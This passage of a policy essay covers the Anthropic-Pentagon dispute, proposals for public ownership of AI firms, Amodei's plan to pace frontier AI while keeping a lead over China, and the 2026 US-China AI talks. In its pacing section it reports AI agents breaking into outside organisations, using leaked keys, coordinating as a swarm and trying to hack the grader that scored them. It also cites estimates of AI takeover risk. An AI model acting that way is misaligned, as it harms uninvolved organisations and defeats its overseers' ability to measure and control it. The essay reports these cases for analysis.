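On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

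For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work. Civilian agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for other business. The Pentagon has been slow to remove Claude. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the removal deadline had slipped from 27 August to 29 September, and that a revised order in April no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

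The administration is also divided. According to Curi (2026), a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other parts of the government had been working with Anthropic since April on using its Mythos model for cyber defence.

### Who should decide?

The government's defenders see the dispute as a question of democracy, because voters elect a president to command the armed forces and nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes fighter jets does not choose their targets. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them for real-time permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that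 is accurate, he had good reason to object, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions. But he said his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A company is also normally free to decide what it sells, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but a poor one for stopping unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic.

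Congress could decide what the military may do with AI, which would be more democratic than leaving the decision to a contract or a cabinet secretary. Duffy argues that this is Congress's job. Before the deadline, Congress's main contribution was a letter in which four senators asked the two sides to keep talking.

Anthropic's supporters see the dispute as evidence against a common assumption among advocates of a national project, that the state would be more careful than companies under commercial pressure. Anthropic said its model was not reliable enough for a lethal task, and the government responded with threats. Inside a state project, Hegseth's January order might have removed both limits without any negotiation. The public learned what happened only because Anthropic could refuse, speak to the press and sue, none of which an engineer in a classified project could do freely.

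The later break-ins by Claude models strengthen Anthropic's technical argument, since a model that attacks real companies because it mistakes its environment for a simulation is unfit to control weapons alone. But they also weaken the case for trusting Anthropic to judge when its models are safe.

The dispute is also limited evidence about how a state project would turn out. Hegseth was arguing about how the military could use a finished model, not about how to train one safely. A government could insist on full control over its weapons and still be very careful about superintelligence, which might threaten its own power. The dispute also involved only one administration, and another might behave differently. It bears more on *U*, the value of an American win, than on *c*, the risk of losing control, because it makes it harder to assume that an American government with AGI would accept limits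 on surveillance or force just because the system's builders advised them.

### Proposals for public ownership

While the Pentagon was trying to control Anthropic without owning it, others were proposing public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the government 50% ownership, but Congress has not enacted it. At Anthropic's February valuation, half of Anthropic alone would be worth $190 billion, almost a thousand times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

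A president may not need a new law to acquire smaller stakes. In August 2025, the Trump administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. AI companies that want public money for data centres or power stations might face similar terms.

Non-voting government shares in an AI company would give taxpayers part of the profits but little say over safety. Voting shares would let officials influence what the company builds and whom it serves. The public can share in the wealth from AI without voting shares, and the Anthropic dispute is a good reason to be wary of them, since a government with half the votes could have replaced Amodei instead of threatening him.

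The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise AI companies if the market failed them. If investors stopped paying for data centres and a major developer faced collapse, the government might have to choose between bailing the company out and letting it fail. Taking ownership would at least give the public something for its money. The closest American precedent is probably General Motors. The government took about 60% of the carmaker during its 2009 bankruptcy, left managers to run it, and sold its last shares by the end of 2013, losing roughly $11 billion overall.

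That precedent is reassuring evidence that government ownership can be temporary, but a government would find it much harder to give up a company close to AGI than a carmaker. The government's intelligence agencies and armed forces would have strong reasons to keep the company.

Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist who wants to keep AI out of oligarchs' hands, argues from the left for nationalisation without waiting for a market failure. His premise is similar to Aschenbrenner's complaint about letting start-ups develop superintelligence, though their politics are very different. But the new owner would be the government that had just tried to remove Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nationalisation would take power from a few executives, but it would spread that power more widely only if Congress, the courts and the public could control the officials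 who received it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both outright government ownership and softer forms of control. The Anthropic case supports his view because it shows how much pressure the state can apply using only contracts and security rules. A government that also owned shares in a company would have more ways to punish it for disagreeing, and more reason to favour it over competitors. But if the government had no control at all, a private company might still agree to a dangerous military use to win a contract, or refuse a legitimate one because its chief executive disliked the president.

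These arguments have little to do with beating China. Schneier and Nathan Sanders's argument is about failing companies, and Ackerman's is about private power. Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China commission did connect state involvement to the race, but they wanted Washington to help American laboratories go faster, whereas in its dispute with Anthropic it spent months trying to exclude one of the best.

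## Keeping a lead in order to slow down

Dario Amodei is the best-known defender of a middle position on racing China. Since 2024 he has argued that democracies should stay ahead in AI, and in 2026 he began to argue that they should also slow down. Whether they can do both depends mostly on how many months of caution a lead allows.

### The entente and Tegmark's reply

In October 2024, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about the good AI could do for health, science and poor countries. In a passage on peace and democracy, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. Its members would secure their chip supply, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from their adversaries. They would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries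 that supported them. Amodei expected that as more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would conclude that they were better off taking the same offer than fighting a stronger opponent.

This plan was meant to protect democracy more than to make AI safe. Opponents of AI safety laws were warning that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct", but still wanted a way to have both safety and a lead.

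Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the entente proposal the same month in an essay called "The Hopium Wars". He argued that developers were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A coalition that raced to AGI and got there first would therefore not have won, because it could not control what it had built. He proposed that the United States and China each set binding safety standards for their own companies, which would allow useful "tool AI" but not AGI. Neither would have to trust the other, because each government has its own reasons to fear an AI that could overthrow it. The two could then press the rest of the world to follow.

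Tegmark's argument rests on the risk of losing control of AGI, so it applies even for someone who thinks a Chinese win would be terrible. But it assumes that both governments believe in the danger and that regulators can tell a useful tool from a step towards AGI. The second assumption looks weaker now that ordinary coding products do much of the work of AI research. Amodei could reply that the purpose of a lead is to provide time to solve the control problem, though the strength of that reply depends on how many months the lead provides.

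### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

In July 2026, Anthropic was still asking for a bigger lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity for "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Their letter was based on the claim that companies were close to fully automating AI research, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

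In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September, Amodei went further and gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If this continued unchecked, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control the results.

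His second reason was an incident at OpenAI. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No one had noticed until then that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Amodei described a swarm of agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their work, which would have let them get top marks without doing the work.

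*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, lists several break-ins that summer besides the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, pulled US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity.

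The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is one executive's judgement, but the incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate in ways a test of a single model would miss.

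Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers could have done little with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the failures that safety researchers want to understand, and he believed even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

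### Three steps, three different leads

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same sort of access as its own employees, to check its training methods and report incidents. He compared these evaluators to supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

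The steps matter because a company can use only its lead over its closest competitor. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of every Chinese developer. If Anthropic stops alone, OpenAI catches up after a month. If all the American companies stop together, they can stop for six months before a Chinese developer catches up. An agreement with China would remove that limit if nobody else was close behind. But American competitors that agree to hold back might break antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

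Without China's participation, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Amodei therefore wanted to increase the lead as well as use it. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to chips has since done much to restrict that use of foreign data centres.

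### What a lead buys

A lead is the number of months a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. If the American companies have a lead of *L* months and slow to a fraction *s* of their full speed while China keeps going at full speed, China gains 1 − *s* months on them every month and draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In that time the Americans make progress that would have taken them *sL*/(1 − *s*) months at full speed. The difference is the extra time they gain by slowing down, and it is always *L*.

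With a lead of six months, the options look like this:

| American pace | Months until China draws level | Months' worth of American progress | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Quarter speed | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Half speed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 90% speed | 60 | 54 | 6 |

A year at half speed gives safety researchers only six extra months, the same as a six-month pause, because at full speed the Americans would have made that year's progress in six months.

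A gentler pace just spreads the same six months over more progress, which can be a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, warns that a constant slowdown uses up most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is worth more later, when the systems are more dangerous and also more useful as research assistants. On this view, the United States should save much of its lead until after AI has fully automated software engineering. The group's members give median forecasts for that between 2027 and 2030. Saving the lead is also risky, because it may be gone by then.

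Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which needs a lead of 12 to 24 months, but most estimates put the present lead at two to seven months. He thought that restrictions on China could widen it significantly over three to five years, according to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), but the swarm he feared might arrive within one year.

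The companies also can't safely use their whole lead to slow down. If they want to finish two months ahead of China, a six-month lead lets them slow down by only four months. And if they believe they are seven months ahead but are actually three, a seven-month pause leaves them four months behind. When the lead runs out, the two countries are level, with more capable AI than before and no agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a rival that close gives the leader a strong reason to drop its precautions.

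### How the lead can grow or vanish

An American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. The arithmetic so far does not include this effect. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

That would double the time available. Suppose the raw lead is six months, and that half of China's speed comes from its own work while the other half is proportional to the American pace. If the Americans stop, China moves at half speed and needs 12 months to catch up. If they go at half speed, China goes at three-quarter speed and needs 24 months to catch up, instead of the 12 it would need at full speed. In both cases the Americans can take 12 months longer than they would at full speed, so the lead is effectively a year.

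When the leader sprints, by contrast, copying keeps its lead from growing. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and outsiders can reconstruct a method from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that a breakthrough may spread faster once other laboratories know it is possible, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb would work.

Theft can reduce *L* to zero overnight, as Aschenbrenner warned, and Parrack calls a lead that China can steal "functionally illusory". Progress that Chinese spies can copy adds nothing lasting to the lead, so American companies would lose little by slowing down to secure their data centres, and could end up further ahead at the stage that matters most. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument. The argument fails if companies use the slowdown to save money without improving their security.

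Self-improvement could widen or narrow the lead. If China automates its research and doubles its speed while the Americans make no progress, a six-month gap at today's pace closes in three months. But automated research requires chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the chips used, that 3.5-fold advantage might make the American laboratory about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then need more than 11 months to do what the American one does in six, and the American laboratory could slow to about 53% of full speed and keep its lead indefinitely.

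That result would overturn the six-month limit, but Chinese developers seem to have narrowed the gap since 2025, which they could not have done at half the American speed. Copying probably explains much of why they have moved faster than that, so the United States may get the advantage Parrack describes only if it can stop the copying. China could also pool its chips. Four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have slightly more compute than the single American one in his comparison.

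#### What the extra time is worth

Racing also causes delays. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A company that races but loses two months a year to accidents averages about 83% of its full speed. A steadier pace could be almost as fast if it avoided the accidents.

The AI Futures Project supposes, only as an example, that automated AI research at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful pacing could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. These figures can go into the formula for the value of a race, assuming that a Chinese win is worth half as much as an American one and that China would run the full 75% risk if it pulled ahead. A race that gives the United States an 85% chance of being first is then worth about 0.23. Pacing is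 worth more than that as long as the American chance of being first stays above about 22%.

For someone who puts the risks at 10% for a race and 5% for pacing, pacing is better only if America's chance of winning stays above 76.5%, which means pacing can lower that chance by no more than 8.5 percentage points. At this level of risk, Amodei's rule that democracies should never slow down by more than their lead is sensible. At the AI Futures Project's level, the rule may be too strict, because pacing would be worth even a large chance of falling behind.

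Most safety rules would use up far less than the whole lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that means 2% slower progress, a country with a six-month lead would stay ahead for 25 years. This is a strong answer to the claim that any regulation hands victory to China. It doesn't cover Amodei's proposal for a much bigger slowdown, and Alexander notes that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too.

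### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to let in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right" (both quoted in *Dario Is Right*, Grech, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

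President Trump refused. In Ireland on 13 September he accepted that the government could add guardrails, but said that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called the warnings a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who also thinks people exaggerate the risks. On social media, Trump wrote that the country needed no safeguard except a strong and smart president. His position is consistent if there is no danger, since slowing down would then be pure loss. But in June his own administration acted as if there was some danger, when it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, because the United States has no AI safety law.

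David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. He also told the companies that they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. That is true, but a company that slows down alone will fall behind once it has used up its lead over its nearest competitor.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed much of the diagnosis but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a rule that kept companies in their current positions would benefit it. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have governments set the pace and outsiders check it, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

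Other critics disagreed about China. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sided with Trump. Vagle's *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argued that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge what Beijing can do. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, took a position between the two, arguing that the United States should make a serious effort to get China to show restraint in return.

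#### The Chinese response

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In an editorial, the state-backed *Global Times* dismissed the safety argument as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*). Two days later the newspaper quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

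Part of this reading is accurate, though state media have an obvious interest in it. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down, and Amodei did ask for both. He could answer that Beijing will bargain only with a country it can't easily overtake. But a Chinese official who reads that America will use the next three to five years to widen its lead has good reason to hurry, and little reason to believe that the restrictions would end once China agreed to slow down.

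In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If he is right, Washington would eventually have to offer to give up some of its lead, and Amodei's three steps do not include such an offer.

#### Is a Chinese lead really so dangerous?

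In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, challenges the reason for the limit. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei wrote that China's projects would run the alignment risks that American companies try to prevent, and that if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

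Bauschard asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons would be a serious threat if American systems could neither detect nor repair the damage, but the threat would come from that specific gap rather than from how Chinese models rank overall.

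Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This is a little unfair, since Amodei presented the two as alternatives, with domination as the danger if China succeeds in aligning its AI. The main objection is much stronger. In setting his limit, Amodei treats a Chinese lead of even one month as unacceptable, but nothing in the passage about drones shows that a month would be enough to dominate anyone. If a short Chinese lead would be bad but survivable, democracies could accept slowing down by somewhat more than their own lead. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead may also be dangerous, since Beijing could decide it was running out of time and act against Taiwan.

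### From essays to limits

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He also outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

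Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with most of Amodei's proposals. Amodei answered the worry about China by pointing out that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he backed three export control bills. Mowshowitz agreed, but his main complaint was that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Tegmark's old objection therefore still applies. If controlling a superintelligence takes 10 years of research, a lead of six months or two years is not enough.

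A speed limit also needs something for regulators to measure. The AI Futures Project suggests rules about how companies use their chips. For instance, companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, but a company gains little by passing off capability research as safety research if its competitors can read the results. Regulators could also bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, which would slow a runaway process most when it was fastest.

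On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported. As a measure, they suggested perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

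Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious, because a limit that leaves out such gains would let the most worrying kind of progress continue. But the objection is about how to measure progress, and the heads of both companies now say publicly that there should be a limit.

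Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Reason* magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A permanent American ban would outlast any lead, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build or expects China to stop as well. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That is close to Amodei's speed limit, although Amodei wants to stay ahead in the race that Casar's allies want to stop.

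## The US–China talks of 2026

Amodei's third step, an agreement with authoritarian governments, requires Washington and Beijing to negotiate about AI. In 2026 they discussed it at three summits and in one round of trade talks. A catastrophe could hit both countries, so the talks test whether their shared interest in avoiding one changes what they do. Statements of concern are weak evidence because they don't commit a government to anything. A step that limited a government's own freedom, such as capping training or admitting foreign inspectors, would be much stronger evidence.

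### Earlier steps

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that decision, included no way to check compliance, and restated a 2022 US policy. The two countries could agree on something machines should never do, at least when neither gave anything up.

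In July 2025, three days after Trump published his plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based there. The plan calls for common standards, safety testing and help for poorer countries, but it sets no limit on how capable AI may become. The plan also serves China's diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

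Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with giving AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. However, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Officials discussed AI again on 20 September in New York, where Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade talks gets it the attention of senior officials, but it also lets either side withhold cooperation on safety to win a concession on tariffs.

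### The Washington summit

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, and his visit ended the next day. Each government then published its own text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
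| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing kept writing "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the difference is harmless as long as Beijing means the same by "AI". Neither side's text mentions machines far more capable than people, but a reader who knows how researchers use "superintelligence" could easily conclude that the two presidents had agreed to discuss them.

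The most useful result was the incident channel. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese laboratory's systems, a prompt message from Washington might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for sabotage. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. But the White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

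Governments can also pass on only what they know, so a fast channel between them depends on companies reporting incidents quickly. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that its agent had got into the Medicare portal. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, the channel would have been no help until OpenAI told the US government.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

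Within days, officials disagreed about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries could still reach a bilateral deal, but these positions make it harder to extend one to other countries.

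Some people close to the talks wanted more detail. A Chinese participant told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and the two sides planned to make progress on specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested starting with a shared definition of a major risk. The next task would be to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Without those answers, a channel gives the two governments little more than a way to contact each other.

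### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan included no commitment to slow development. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

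The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the summit. The Chinese side had already expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a video call on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's account of the call does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes'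 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this view to Xi and does not say that Trump accepted it.

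The most specific claim came from Bessent the next day. In a television interview covered in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

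These are very different promises. Suppose an officer orders an attack and releases a hundred drones that choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the last, narrower version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the promise about "any military decisions". The narrower version is also easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

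Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the meeting. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which might satisfy the loose American wording. But the September texts suggest a meeting of officials with its own agenda, and neither government appears to have published an account of one, so outsiders can't judge what any such meeting achieved. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system.

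In the trade talks, the two governments agreed on a $30 billion tariff reduction in September and discussed roughly $60 billion in November, but their talks on AI produced nothing measurable. So far, their shared interest has been enough to get them to talk about AI, but not to get either to accept a limit. This fits the early stages of a trust dilemma, but it also fits a race in which both governments want to look responsible.

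Xi has asked for safeguards more consistently than Trump has, which is mildly encouraging. But the country that is behind gains more from limits on the one ahead, and China has not offered to stop its own companies from training more capable models.

### What a binding agreement would need

Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, argued in 2025 that even the winner of a race to AGI would need something close to an arms-control agreement. Being first doesn't make a country safe if its rival can build AGI later. Adler's example is a Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control even a small percentage of the time. The United States would still face that danger if it had a more reliable system for disrupting China's command.

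He concludes that the United States would have to keep China below some level of AI capability and verify that it had stopped. China has the same interest in limiting the United States. Without verification, a defeated rival could continue its work in secret and eventually catch up, or lose control of its AI while rushing.

A decisive strategic advantage might let the winner of the race impose inspections, but Adler doubts that the United States can count on one, and Beijing has no obvious reason to accept inspections from a rival with a smaller lead. If he is right, verification methods are valuable to both sides of the racing debate. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes both faster work on verification technology and a longer American lead over China.

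#### A limit both sides can measure

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that shows what a strict version would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe. People could keep using many existing AI applications. The main limit would be on computing, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, and any further training of an existing model that used more than 10²³.

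This ceiling is very low. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as much computing as it would allow, and Grok 3 about 350 times as much. Members would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it where monitors could check its use.

The threshold for registration is so low because of how quickly hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ calculations. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed. Sixteen chips would need about five years, but a thousand would need only 29 days. Inspectors could therefore miss a small group of chips with little risk, but they would need to find any large one.

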